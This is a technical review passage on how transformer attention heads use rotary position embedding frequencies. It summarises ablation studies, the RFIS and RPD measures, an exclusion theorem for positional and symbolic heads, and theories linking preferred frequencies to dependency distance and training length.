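If slow pairs are useful because their angles are stable, fast pairs should be nearly useless for finding content far away. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) start from this idea in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*. When the target could be at any of thousands of distances, the angle of a fast pair could be anything. No query and key can make the pair's contribution reliably positive, so the model gains little from learning to use it.

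The first test used a small attention model of width 128, which learned 1,000 combinations of a query, a key and a value. At each step, the model received a random 128 of the keys and their values, at positions up to 2,048, and had to return the value that belonged to a given query. With RoPE, it learned small entries for the fast-rotating pairs. Removing those pairs hardly affected the loss, while removing the slow-rotating ones raised it greatly. The same model without RoPE showed neither effect, so the rotation caused the imbalance in this task.

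Chiang and Yogatama then tested three language models with heads of width 128. Each question came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They identified retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the input, by measuring how much attention each head paid from the question and answer to the documents. They masked either the fastest-rotating or the slowest-rotating coordinates in these heads. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three positions of the relevant document.

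| Coordinates masked | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Fastest 16 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fastest 32 | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Slowest 16 | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

In Llama, the effect of masking the slowest 16 coordinates depended strongly on how far the answer was from the question. Accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, but rose slightly, from 49% to 52%, when it was in the last document, next to the question. The pattern was weaker in OLMo, while Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

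Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, added the random control that this experiment lacked. Bayram removed coordinates from 30 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 and tested needle retrieval at 4,096 tokens. Removing the slowest 32 coordinates reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing 32 random ones left it at 98%. Removing the slowest 16 from retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 89%, while removing them from other heads in the same layers left it at 100%. Removing slow coordinates harmed retrieval in all five models tested, although the size of the effect depended on how many retrieval heads were included.

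Bayram also removed the 16 coordinates with the largest query weights, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Size alone is therefore an unreliable guide to which coordinates a head needs, and this is a reason to be cautious about the length measurements in Gemma.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, found that retrieval heads need only a small part of their vectors to locate relevant tokens. They trained a projection that compresses each unrotated query and key to 16 numbers, and used the result to choose which tokens the head should read, with a recall of over 90%. The heads still computed their final attention weights from the full rotated vectors.

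Removing fast pairs at long range can improve a model. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) let each pair contribute to a token's score only if the token's distance from the query is within that pair's period. At a distance of 10,000 tokens, this leaves roughly the slower half of the pairs in Qwen3 8B. Without retraining, the model's score on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, rose from 35.7 to 40.0, and three of the four other models they tested also improved. They attribute the gain to removing distant false matches, like the one at distance 45 in the worked example of a previous-token head.

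## Is it true that fast rotations carry position and slow ones carry content?

Positional heads in trained models rely mainly on fast pairs, and heads that retrieve distant content depend on slow ones. Barbero and colleagues generalised from this pattern, claiming that fast rotations carry position and slow ones carry content. Later experiments support this claim for the fastest and slowest pairs. Among moderately slow pairs, however, speed doesn't reliably predict what a pair does, and the vector lengths used to support the original claim aren't enough to determine it.

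### Measuring what a pair contributes

The lengths of a pair's query and key parts set an upper limit on its contribution to the score, so a pair with short parts can't have a strong influence. A pair with long parts may still have little influence. For example, it may add the same amount to every token's score, which has no effect after the softmax.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) instead uses score energy, the average of Aⱼ² over many pairs of tokens, where Aⱼ is the amplitude of dimension pair j's wave. The paper describes score energy as a direct measure of the dimension pair's contribution to the score. But Aⱼ is the product of the query and key lengths in that dimension pair, so score energy has the same limitations. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so neither measure can show whether a dimension pair's rotation matters.

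Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, introduced two measures that alter a pair's contribution and record how the head's attention changes. Let s be the list of scores that a query gives to every token it can see, and cⱼ the list of pair j's contributions to those scores. The RoPE Frequency Importance Score (RFIS) removes the pair:

RFISⱼ = average of D(softmax(s), softmax(s − cⱼ)).

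D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of attention weights, a and b, with their midpoint h = (a + b)/2:

D(a, b) = (1 / (2 ln 2)) Σᵢ [aᵢ ln(aᵢ/hᵢ) + bᵢ ln(bᵢ/hᵢ)].

It is 0 if the weights stay the same and approaches 1 if the head moves all its weight to different tokens.

RoPE Positional Dependence (RPD) keeps the pair's content but undoes its rotation. It replaces each contribution Aⱼ cos(ωⱼm + φⱼ) with Aⱼ cos φⱼ, which is what the same query and key would contribute at distance 0. If cⱼ⁰ is the list of replacements, then

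RPDⱼ = average of D(softmax(s), softmax(s − cⱼ + cⱼ⁰)).

A small example shows why only RPD isolates position. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and a single rotary pair with an amplitude of 5 gives one of them nearly all the weight. If the pair rotates very slowly and matches content, the chosen key points the same way as the query and the other key points the opposite way. If it is the fastest pair and selects the previous token, the two keys are identical and differ only in their distance from the query (1 and 4 tokens, say). Removing the pair leaves the head with equal weights in both cases, so RFIS is about 0.31 for both. Undoing the rotation hardly affects the slow pair's content match, so its RPD is close to 0. For the fast pair, undoing the rotation gives the two identical keys the same score, so its RPD is about 0.31.

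RPD has limits too. It changes one pair at a time, so it can miss a positional signal that several pairs share. It also depends on input length, because a slow pair that barely turns over 4,000 tokens may turn a long way over 30,000. A low RPD therefore means only that the pair's rotation has little effect at the distances tested.

### Testing heads by moving tokens

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia and colleagues define the two kinds of behaviour without reference to frequencies. They consider a query at the end of an input and every possible reordering of the tokens before it. A head acts positionally on that input if each position keeps its score whichever token moves there. It acts symbolically, their term for content matching, if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. If s(k, j) is the score of token k at position j, and each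 token starts at the position with its own number, the definitions are

positional: s(k, j) = s(j, j) for every k and j;

symbolic: s(k, j) = s(k, k) for every k and j.

A NoPE head is symbolic on every input. A head whose keys are all identical is positional, and the slash heads in Gemma and Llama have nearly identical keys.

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can only be both if it gives all the tokens the same score. Their exclusion theorem also covers heads that come close to both:

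variance of the scores ≤ P + S.

P is the average squared change in a position's score when a random token replaces the one there, and S is the average squared change in a token's score when it moves to a random position. The proof compares the scores of two tokens, j and k, in two steps. Replacing token j with token k at position j changes the score little if P is small. Moving token k to its own position then changes the score little if S is small. If both are small, the original scores of j and k must be close, so the attention weights are nearly uniform.

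A head can fall into neither of the theorem's two classes. Gemma's apostrophe head, for example, attends to a particular token in a particular place. Its scores depend on both content and position, so they change under either test.

Urrutia and colleagues applied the definitions to real models with a binding task. Each prompt lists 256 people and their favourite colours, then asks for one person's colour. They swapped pairs of entries and used cosine similarity to compare the attention to each pair before and after the swap. Suppose a head gives the first of two entries nine times as much attention as the second. If the first place still gets nine times as much after the swap, the head's positional score is 1 and its symbolic score is 0.22. If the greater attention follows the entry instead, the scores are reversed. If the head attends equally to both entries, both scores are 1.

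They tested Gemma 2 2B, two Qwen2 models and two Llama 3.2 models. In Gemma, heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers more symbolic. The same heads also behaved differently depending on the question. Symbolic behaviour was more common when the question was about the first person in the list, but positional behaviour gradually became more common as the questions moved to people further down.

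Urrutia and colleagues then calculated both scores for each rotary pair separately, as if it were a whole head. Slow pairs were mostly symbolic and moderately fast pairs mostly positional, as the two-way division predicts. But the fastest pairs often scored high on both, which implies nearly uniform attention by the exclusion theorem.

The fastest pairs are still useful, since Gemma 7B's previous-token head depends on them. They may appear to attend uniformly because many heads have short vectors in these pairs, so the scores hardly differ between tokens. The test may also miss some of what the pairs do, because it averages attention over each entry in the list. An entry such as "Alice likes the color Red" is about as long as the fastest pair's period of six tokens, so a pair could strongly favour one token within every entry and still appear to attend uniformly.

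### Models with a single frequency

The scores show how frequency and behaviour go together, but not whether a head could do the same job at another speed. To find out, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models with one layer, one head and one rotary pair, each at a different frequency. The models had 32 tokens of context and learned one of two tasks:

- In the index task, the last token is a number, and the model must return the symbol at that position.
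- In the retrieval task, each token combines a symbol with a number. The last token is a symbol, and the model must return the number that goes with it.

A head that acts symbolically can't solve the index task, because reordering the context would not change its output. A simple head that acts positionally can't solve the retrieval task, because moving the answer would make it return a different token. As expected, the trained models did best on retrieval with slow rotation or none, and best on the index task with faster rotation.

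The successful index models used an arrangement that Urrutia and colleagues had also built by hand. All keys point in the same direction, while the query's direction depends on the requested position j. The score at position i is then proportional to cos(ω(j − i)), which peaks at j. In one pair of a Gemma 2 head that behaved positionally, the queries and keys formed a similar pattern.

On the index task, models whose rotation was too slow did worst when the answer was in the middle of the context, so accuracy plotted against the answer's position was U-shaped. A token in the middle has neighbors with similar scores on both sides, while a token at either end has them on only one. In the hand-built head, if the pair makes about half a turn over the context and its scores range from −1 to 1, the requested token gets about 6.4% of the attention weight at either end and 4.2% in the middle.

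On the retrieval task, models whose rotation was too fast showed the opposite curve, with accuracy highest in the middle. Because the rotating pair of dimensions turns so far across the context, no choice of phase aligns a match equally well at every position. Urrutia and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two symbols and a pair that makes half a turn over n tokens. The best compromise gives a match at position j a score of sin(πj/n), which is highest in the middle and falls towards zero at the ends.

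They compare the U-shaped curve to the tendency of language models to miss information in the middle of long prompts. The resemblance is suggestive, but a one-pair model with 32 tokens of context is weak evidence about what causes the tendency in a large model.

The word "fast" is also misleading, because even the fastest pair in these experiments makes only one turn over the whole input. In a model with base 10,000 and a head width of 128, the pairs that make between half a turn and one turn over 4,096 tokens are roughly pairs 45 to 50 of 64, which are among the slow ones. A head that uses one pair to find any position in a long input must use a slow one, because a faster pair would produce peaks at several positions.

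A third task needs both content and position. The requested symbol occurs twice, and the model must return the number from its last occurrence. Models with one frequency failed, but a model with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair could solve it. In the hand-built solution, the unrotated pair finds the symbol. The slow pair turns so little over the input that its contribution always decreases with distance, which favours the later occurrence. The slow pair therefore carries position here, contrary to the claim that slow rotations carry content.

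### Position dependence among the slow pairs

Shi and colleagues applied RFIS and RPD to three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using book excerpts of up to 32,768 tokens. To identify the heads most involved in retrieval, they separately measured how much each head attended from a question to the passage containing the answer.

In Qwen3 4B, the model they examined most closely, attention heads showed two patterns, separated by a band of moderately slow pairs. Heads with a strong retrieval tendency depended mostly on pairs slower than this band. These pairs had high RFIS but usually low RPD, so removing them changed the attention weights a lot, while undoing their rotation usually had much less effect. Heads with a weaker retrieval tendency often depended on the band itself and on faster pairs, where RPD was also high. Llama 3.1 had both patterns too.

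Many heads combined the two patterns. This doesn't conflict with the exclusion theorem, because some pairs in a head can respond to position and others to content, and their sum then depends on both. Local attention also didn't correspond closely to fast pairs. The share of a head's attention that went to the most recent 128 tokens, excluding the first token as a likely sink, had no clear relation to the frequencies the head used.

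The band is slow, and its location depends on the training length. In a 380-million-parameter model that Shi and colleagues trained on 2,048-token sequences, it consisted of two pairs with periods of about 2,650 and 3,530 tokens. When they undid the rotation of these two pairs in the trained model, average accuracy on six retrieval tasks fell from 27.7% to 21.6%. Doing the same to two much slower pairs, with periods of about 26,500 and 35,300 tokens, left it at 27.6%. The drop shows that retrieving content can depend on positional information, even in prompts no longer than the training length.

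The results for Gemma 7B most directly challenge the original evidence for the division. The model's training length was about 8,000 tokens, yet its pairs had high RPD up to about pair 120 of 128, which has a period of more than 35,000 tokens. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the slow region where Barbero and colleagues found long vectors depends strongly on position. They suggest that details of Gemma's design or training may explain why high RPD extends so far, but they do not test this. Some retrieval heads in the middle layers still used slow pairs with comparatively low RPD, so the slow region seems to carry both position and content.

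### Why slow does not mean non-positional

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie object more generally to the two-way division, because a slow pair's contribution still changes with distance, even though it changes little from one token to the next. They compare frequencies to lenses, each with a field and a resolution. The field is the range over which a greater distance always turns the pair further from its starting point, which is half a period, or π/ω. The resolution is the shortest distance at which the cosine of the pair's rotation angle has dropped by a chosen amount.

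With base 10,000 and a head width of 128, the slowest pair's field is about 27,200 tokens, while the fastest pair's is about three. If the required drop is 0.1, the slowest pair's resolution is about 3,900 tokens, so it can help a head distinguish the current paragraph from one several thousand tokens back.

A single slow pair can carry both content and position, as the pair that marks the first token in Gemma's apostrophe head does. It separates the first token from the others by content. But the vectors that Barbero and colleagues report imply that it also gives an ordinary token 4,500 tokens back a score about 3.5 lower than it gives an identical token nearby. On its own, this difference would give the nearby token more than 30 times the attention weight. The difference probably matters little in this head, which gives most of its weight to the first token or an apostrophe. The rotary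 offset feature that Jonasson found in Phi-1 is a more clearly positional use of a slow pair.

*Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) undid the rotation of the slowest quarter of the pairs in several models and measured perplexity on inputs of 4,096 tokens. In Llama 2, perplexity rose from 2.5 to more than 100, although all these pairs have periods longer than 6,000 tokens. In Llama 3, perplexity did not change. Llama 3's larger base gives these pairs periods of at least 118,000 tokens, so they hardly rotate within 4,096 tokens and there is little rotation to undo.

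Phi-3 does not fit this explanation. Its perplexity rose from 2.8 to 46 when the researchers stopped rotating only the slowest tenth of pairs, which turn less than a fiftieth of a radian over the input. The researchers suggest that the model's sparse attention may be responsible, but it is hard to see how such a small change of angle could have so large an effect. The damage in Llama 2 shows that the trained model depends on its slow pairs rotating, but it is not conclusive either, because the model had no chance to adapt.

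The formula for RoPE also gives little reason to expect a clean division, since content and position interact inside each pair's cosine. *Deconstructing Positional Information* argues that this interaction is a distinctive property of RoPE and tests it with a synthetic task that requires the model to combine position and content, on which RoPE did significantly better than other encodings. The same interaction hurt RoPE in the letter-and-offset task of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, so whether it helps seems to depend on how the task combines position and content.

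### Can the conflicting findings be reconciled?

Earlier studies seem to disagree about which pairs matter. Positional heads depend on fast pairs that matter little to retrieval heads, and slow pairs are essential to retrieval. Yet Barbero and colleagues found that the slowest pairs can be left unrotated. Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy*, try to reconcile such results with a measure applied to each pair separately.

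They describe the method in more detail in a shorter Japanese paper, *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明* (岡, 花房 and colleagues, 2026). For each pair, they record the length of the query at every position in a text and treat this series of lengths as a signal. They split the signal into waves and calculate the share pₖ of its power in each of K frequency bins. The frequency entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ K.

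It is 0 if all the power is in one bin and 1 if the power is spread evenly. These bins describe how the length of the query fluctuates along the text, not how fast the pair rotates.

The measure has two versions. One averages over windows of 1,024 tokens, and its lowest values identify pairs whose queries are long throughout the text, which the researchers call frequency bands. The other covers the whole text, and its lowest values identify pairs whose queries grow and shrink in a regular rhythm. In Llama 4 Scout, which has both rotated and unrotated layers, the rhythmic pairs appeared clearly only in the rotated layers. The unrotated layers had more frequency bands than the rotated ones, so rotation cannot be the only cause of them, although the comparison with value vectors in Gemma might suggest that it is.

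To see which pairs mattered, the researchers shrank the queries and keys of selected pairs in Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Shrinking the pairs in the frequency bands increased perplexity, but shrinking the rhythmic pairs slightly reduced it, most clearly in Llama 4. They also shrank the vectors of the rhythmic pairs, together with other pairs they considered redundant, to a tenth of their length, which cuts each pair's contribution to a hundredth. Accuracy on three standard benchmarks hardly changed.

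The important bands differed between layers and were not consistently among the fast or the slow pairs. Oka and colleagues therefore argue that findings conflict because the studies examined different layers and pairs. This may be part of the explanation, but frequency entropy can't show whether a pair carries position or content, because it depends only on the lengths of the queries, which rotation doesn't change. Most of the benchmarks were also short, so they provide little evidence about retrieval over long distances.

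The earlier findings conflict less when we consider what each experiment changed. Barbero and colleagues stopped slow pairs from rotating but kept their content, whereas Chiang and Yogatama removed whole coordinates, and only in retrieval heads. The content in a slow pair can be essential even if its rotation is not. A fast pair that is useless to a retrieval head can still be essential to a previous-token head.

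### What remains of the division

A pair's rotation speed limits how a head can use it, but leaves more than one use open. A fast pair can't match content at arbitrary distances, so heads use it to find nearby positions, to recognise content at a particular nearby position, or hardly at all. A slow pair can't tell neighbouring positions apart without enormous vectors, but it can match content, carry coarse position, or do both at once. The evidence for the limit on fast pairs is strong, since the limit follows from the formula and agrees with the removal experiments. Many slow pairs do carry content, but this is not a general rule.

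## What decides which frequencies a model uses?

In the study that introduced score energy, Wu and colleagues measured how that energy was spread over the frequencies of Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after training. With random weights, the spectrum was almost flat. After training, most of the energy was in a limited range of slow rotary pairs, and the spectrum was similar for general instructions and school mathematics problems. This concentration must therefore come from the learned query and key weights, not from the prompt.

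Proposed explanations for which frequencies a model uses are based on different factors: the distances over which parts of the training data depend on each other, the need to keep distant tokens from getting high attention scores, and the length of the training sequences.

### Matching the distances in the data

Wu and colleagues argue that training selects frequencies to suit the data. Their theory builds on the trade-off between a pair's field, π/ω, and its resolution. Slowing the pair widens the field but makes the resolution coarser in the same proportion.

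Suppose that the information a prediction depends on lies at distances up to W. The theory measures how well a pair separates distance r from distance 0 by the contrast

1 − cos(ωr),

and averages this contrast over the distances that matter. It also requires the field to cover all of them, so that no two relevant distances give the same contrast. This means that π/ω ≥ W, or ω ≤ π/W. Under this condition ωr never exceeds π, and up to π the contrast grows as ω grows. The average therefore grows too, and the best frequency is the highest one allowed:

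ω* = π/W.

For dependencies that reach back 100 tokens, the best pair turns about 0.031 radians per token and has a period of 200 tokens.

The proof's result depends mostly on the field condition. If the relevant distances are spread evenly from 0 to W, the average contrast is 1 − sin(ωW)/(ωW). It equals 1 at ω = π/W, peaks at 1.22 when ω = 4.49/W, and settles back towards 1 for very fast pairs. Without the condition, the best pair would be 43% faster than the supposed optimum of π/W, and an extremely fast pair would score about as well as that optimum. The condition is reasonable for a pair used alone, but a head has many pairs, and one can resolve another's ambiguities, as in the worked example of a previous-token head.

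To test the theory, Wu and colleagues generated sequences of 4,096 tokens divided into blocks. All tokens in a block shared a hidden value of +1 or −1, and each token was that value plus random noise. They trained separate attention-only models, each with two single-head layers, on block lengths from 32 to 2,048 to predict the token 16 places back. They then calculated the average frequency in each model's second layer on a logarithmic scale, weighting each pair by its share of the score energy.

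The average frequency fell as the block length B increased, and a curve of the form c/B fitted the results with c = 3.02, within 4% of π. This supports the field condition, because contrast alone would favour a constant of at least 6.28 in these data, where short distances are more common than long ones. However, the theorem predicts a single best frequency, while the experiment measures the average of a spectrum, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

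The meaning of W is also debatable here. The requested token was always 16 places back, so the distance to the answer can't explain why the frequency changed. Wu and colleagues took W from the autocorrelation of the data, which extends over a whole block. The models presumably used other tokens in the block as evidence about the hidden value, but the experiment doesn't show this directly.

A task in *AdaRoPE* suggests that the frequencies a head uses depend on the precision it needs as well as the distance it has to cover. A model with one layer and one head had to report whether a marked token was inside a certain window of positions. With a window of 32 tokens and a head of only four pairs, the model relied almost entirely on the second pair. With the usual base of 10,000, that pair turns 0.1 radians per token, very close to π/32. With wider windows, the model used slower frequencies. Wu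 and colleagues define W as the largest relevant distance, so by their theorem a model would use a slow pair even for a narrow window if it were far from the query. The formula fits the window task better if W is the width of the target region.

Ordinary text contains dependencies at many distances, from fixed phrases to the topic of a whole document, so the theorem doesn't predict one best frequency for a language model. Wu and colleagues tested an intermediate case, training 12-layer models on generated mathematics problems that took 2, 5 or 10 operations to solve. Problems with more operations had longer-range dependencies, and the models trained on them used slower frequencies across their layers. These problems were also longer, so this experiment isolates the effect of dependency distance less well than the one with blocks.

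### Lowering the scores of distant tokens

Jonasson starts from what an attention head needs to do. He defines a rotary offset feature as a pair that contributes more at distance 0 than at any other distance within the training length. The one he found in Phi-1 lowers attention scores at distances where the other pairs' waves line up again.

This definition limits both the pair's frequency and the angle between its query and key. Let L be the training length and ψ the angle through which the query must turn to reach the key. Since the query turns by ω for each token of distance, the pair contributes

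A cos(ψ − ωm)

at distance m. If ψ is less than π, the query starts by turning towards the key and the contribution rises, which the definition rules out. If ψ is greater than π, the contribution first falls, reaches its minimum when the remaining angle is π, and then rises again. It returns to its starting value when the remaining angle is 2π − ψ. By then the query has turned through ψ − (2π − ψ) = 2ψ − 2π. The total turn over the training length, ωL, must be smaller than this, so

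ψ > π + ωL/2.

Since ψ can't exceed a full circle, it also follows that

ω < 2π/L.

An offset feature must therefore have a partial-cycle frequency.

The clearest example is pair 12 of the 16 in each head of Phi-1, a model with a training length of 2,048 tokens. This pair turns 0.001 radians per token, or about a third of a circle over the training length, so ψ must be at least 4.17 radians. In the head that Jonasson examined most closely, the pair contributes about −35 to the score at distance 0, before the score is divided by 8, the square root of the head's width. If ψ is exactly at its lower limit, the contribution falls to about −67 at 1,024 tokens and returns to −35 at 2,048. Division by 8 reduces the drop of 32 to 4, so a nearby token gets almost 60 times the attention weight of a token 1,024 tokens away if both have the same score from the other pairs.

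The pair's contribution hardly changes over the first 50 tokens. It lowers all nearby scores by about the same amount, which makes no difference after the softmax. When Jonasson left the pair out of the calculation, the head's pattern stayed the same at short distances, but at some long distances the scores rose enough for the head to attend to tokens there. He calculated this from the head's average query and key rather than by removing the pair from the running model.

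The same arrangement accounts for this head's two attention sinks. Pair 12 rotates so little that an ordinary key contributes negatively throughout the training length. The sinks' keys point the opposite way and contribute positively, so these tokens stand out wherever the query is. On this view, a pair that suppresses attention to distant tokens also provides a sink for unused attention.

The bounds fit other models reasonably well. The frequency limit agrees with the concentration of unusually long keys in partial-cycle pairs. The limit on ψ allows about a third of the possible angles, but 88% of these long keys in Phi-1, 72% in Llama 2 7B and 66% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite fall within it, far more than random angles would give. Loosening the limit by 0.1 radians raises the shares to 94%, 84% and 84%. But the bounds only describe what an offset feature must look like, and do not show that training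 lengthens these keys to lower distant scores.

### A band tied to the training length

Oka and colleagues, in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found that the pairs with long vectors form a band whose location depends on the base and the training length. In a small model trained on 512-token sequences, the band was absent after the first pass through the training data, but it had formed by the sixth and then stayed in place. The band also moved little when developers later extended a model's context. When Llama 2's context was extended from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, the band's average location shifted from pair 53.5 to pair 51.9. The original training length may therefore continue to affect which frequencies a model uses after its context is extended.

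They argue that training favours the pair whose rotation varies most over the training length. The variance of cos(ωm) is near zero for a very slow pair, which barely changes, and approaches 0.5 for a very fast one. It peaks at 0.54 when ωL ≈ 3.66, a period of about 1.7 times the training length. Including both the sine and the cosine moves the optimum to ωL ≈ 4.49, the same value as in frequency matching without the field condition. The two formulas differ only by a factor of 2 when the relevant distances are spread evenly over the training length.

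The maximum is so shallow that variance alone is a weak reason to prefer the band to much faster pairs. The formula's predictions are also less accurate than they seem. For Qwen3 8B, it gives pair 43, but the measured average is 51, which has a period almost six times as long with the model's base of 1,000,000. In small models with a base of 500,000, the formula gives pairs 24, 27 and 31 for training lengths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but the measured averages were about 17, 18 and 17. These averages include heads that use quite different frequencies, so they may not accurately show where any one band is.

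Shi and colleagues located the band more directly, using RFIS and RPD to find the pairs whose contributions and rotations most affected attention. They trained three models with 380 million parameters and 32 pairs per head, changing only the base or the training length.

| Base | Training length | Pairs in the band | Periods (tokens) | Period divided by training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,048 | 21–22 | 2,650 and 3,533 | 1.3 and 1.7 |
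| 1,000,000 | 2,048 | 14–15 | 2,650 and 4,080 | 1.3 and 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 24 | 6,283 | 1.5 |

Raising the base moved the band to different pairs but kept its periods in the same range, so the model evidently uses pairs based on their rotation speed rather than their position in its vectors. Doubling the training length roughly doubled the periods.

Training length isn't the only influence. These models used QKNorm, a common design that normalises the lengths of queries and keys. Without it, the band at a training length of 2,048 moved from pairs 21–22 to about pair 23 with the smaller base, and from pairs 14–15 to 15–16 with the larger one. Qwen3 4B, which had a later training stage on longer sequences, has several bands that vary with depth. The formula fits Gemma 7B badly, as it predicts pair 104 but the model's position dependence is strongest around pairs 110–120.

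The first of these is the model whose retrieval got worse when Shi and colleagues stopped the band from rotating after training. They also stopped nine other sets of two neighbouring pairs, one set at a time, but none of these changes reduced average retrieval accuracy as much. With the band stopped, accuracy on short commonsense questions stayed at about 42.6%. The table gives results, in per cent, for six of the interventions on four of the tasks.

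| Pairs stopped | Periods (tokens) | Average of six tasks | FDA | SWDE | NQ | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.7 | 17.6 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 34.7 |
| 13–14 | 265 and 353 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 27.0 | 13.4 | 25.9 |
| 17–18 | 838 and 1,117 | 23.4 | 10.3 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 28.0 |
| 19–20 | 1,490 and 1,987 | 27.4 | 14.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 35.8 |
| 21–22 (the band) | 2,650 and 3,533 | 21.6 | 2.2 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 33.7 |
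| 23–24 | 4,712 and 6,283 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 23.0 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| 29–30 | about 26,500 and 35,300 | 27.6 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 14.7 | 34.6 |

Stopping the band mainly hurt FDA, SWDE and NQ, the three tasks with the longest prompts. Most FDA and NQ prompts fill the model's 2,000-token limit. The median SQuAD prompt has only 169 tokens, and stopping the band hardly affected that task. Stopping pairs 13 and 14 hurt SQuAD more than stopping any other pairs. For dependencies of 169 tokens, frequency matching gives an optimal period of 338 tokens, close to that of pair 14. Prompt length is only a rough substitute for the distances that matter, and these results come from one small model. Still, they suggest that a model uses different frequencies for different distances, and that it uses the training-length band for distances near the limit.

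### When the model learns its own frequencies

A model with fixed frequencies can only choose among those its designer provided. When Su made the frequencies trainable, they hardly changed, but Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *LeRoPE*. They started with the standard frequencies for a base of 10,000 and multiplied each by a learned factor shared by all heads and layers. They trained models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters on web text.

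The fast pairs stayed close to their standard frequencies, the medium ones slowed down, and the slowest almost stopped rotating. This pattern was similar across model sizes and random seeds. In models trained on longer sequences, the change from nearly standard to greatly slowed frequencies occurred at slower pairs.

One pair near the middle of the spectrum came to dominate the positional part of the scores. In the 2.5-billion-parameter model, this was pair 17 of 32. Its standard period is about 840 tokens, but training lengthened it to 4,170, about twice the training length of 2,048. In models trained on 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the dominant pair had periods of 9,482 and 18,098. In all six models trained on web text, the dominant pair turned between 2.7 and 3.1 radians over the training length, slightly less than half a circle.

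When Karypis and colleagues zeroed this pair, the loss rose by 0.76 from a baseline of 2.31. Zeroing the next most important pair raised it by only 0.07. In comparable models with fixed frequencies, they found smaller positional contributions spread over several pairs, with none dominant. Shi and colleagues found distinct bands in fixed-frequency models, and differences between the measures probably explain part of the discrepancy. Karypis and colleagues averaged contributions at each distance, so positive and negative ones can cancel, while RFIS and RPD count any change in attention.

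Learning the frequencies improved the model only slightly. At the largest size, a model with standard RoPE would have needed 3.4% more computation to reach the same loss. In a smaller model, training from the start with frequencies copied from another run gave 64% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from the frequencies themselves. Simply raising the base to 500,000 gave roughly 60% of the gain. Models do better with some frequencies than others, but they can adapt to an imperfect set with little increase in average loss.

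Standard RoPE gives every head the same frequencies, so it can't show whether different heads would work better with different ones. *AdaRoPE* let each head learn its own frequencies and a factor that scales its attention scores. Deeper layers learned slower frequencies on average, and heads used their dimension pairs more evenly than with standard RoPE. This supports the idea that heads concentrate on a few fixed pairs because the others rotate at unsuitable speeds.

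The two studies differ on whether giving each head separate frequencies improves the model. In *AdaRoPE*, forcing all heads to share one learned set raised the loss of a 430-million-parameter model from 2.663 to 2.685, compared with 2.692 for standard RoPE. Karypis and colleagues found no benefit from separate frequencies in a 217-million-parameter model. But they did not learn a scaling factor for each head, and *AdaRoPE* found that removing this factor raised the loss nearly as much as sharing the frequencies did. The advantage may therefore come from combining separate frequencies with the scaling factor.

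### Where the explanations agree and differ

All the explanations and measurements point to pairs that rotate between a third of a circle and a full circle over the training length.

| Estimate | Turn over the training length (radians) | Period divided by training length |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching, if W is the training length | 3.14 | 2.0 |
| Greatest variance, cosine only | 3.66 | 1.7 |
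| Greatest variance, sine and cosine | 4.49 | 1.4 |
| Limit for offset features | below 6.28 | above 1 |
| Pair 12 in Phi-1 | 2.05 | 3.1 |
| Bands in the three 380-million-parameter models | 3.2 to 4.9 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Dominant learned pair, web text | 2.7 to 3.1 | 2.0 to 2.3 |

The pair with a learned frequency comes closest to frequency matching. It is stronger evidence than the use of one band of fixed frequencies, because the model could adjust that pair's rotation speed continuously.

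If the data change but the training length does not, the preferred frequency should move under frequency matching, but not if length alone sets the band. In the block experiment, the training length was always 4,096 tokens, yet the fitted average frequency fell from about 0.094 to 0.0015 radians per token as the blocks grew, so length can't be the whole explanation, at least for synthetic data.

W and L are harder to separate in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues found that the statistical dependence between tokens falls quickly with distance but remains above zero over long ranges. A longer training sequence therefore exposes the model to longer dependencies, so W grows with L. Karypis and colleagues trained models on both Python code and web text, which allows a rough comparison between kinds of data. At a training length of 2,048, the dominant period was longer for code (5,250 tokens) than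 for web text (4,243). At 8,192, it was shorter for code (16,627) than for web text (18,098). The kind of data may affect the period, but these few runs show no consistent direction.

Another detail of the training is evidence against the idea that models match their frequencies to typical distances. The models could not attend across document boundaries, so only documents longer than 4,096 tokens trained them on greater distances. Most web pages are much shorter, yet the dominant period still roughly doubled when the training length rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. This is consistent with frequency matching if W is the longest distance that matters, but not if W is the typical distance.

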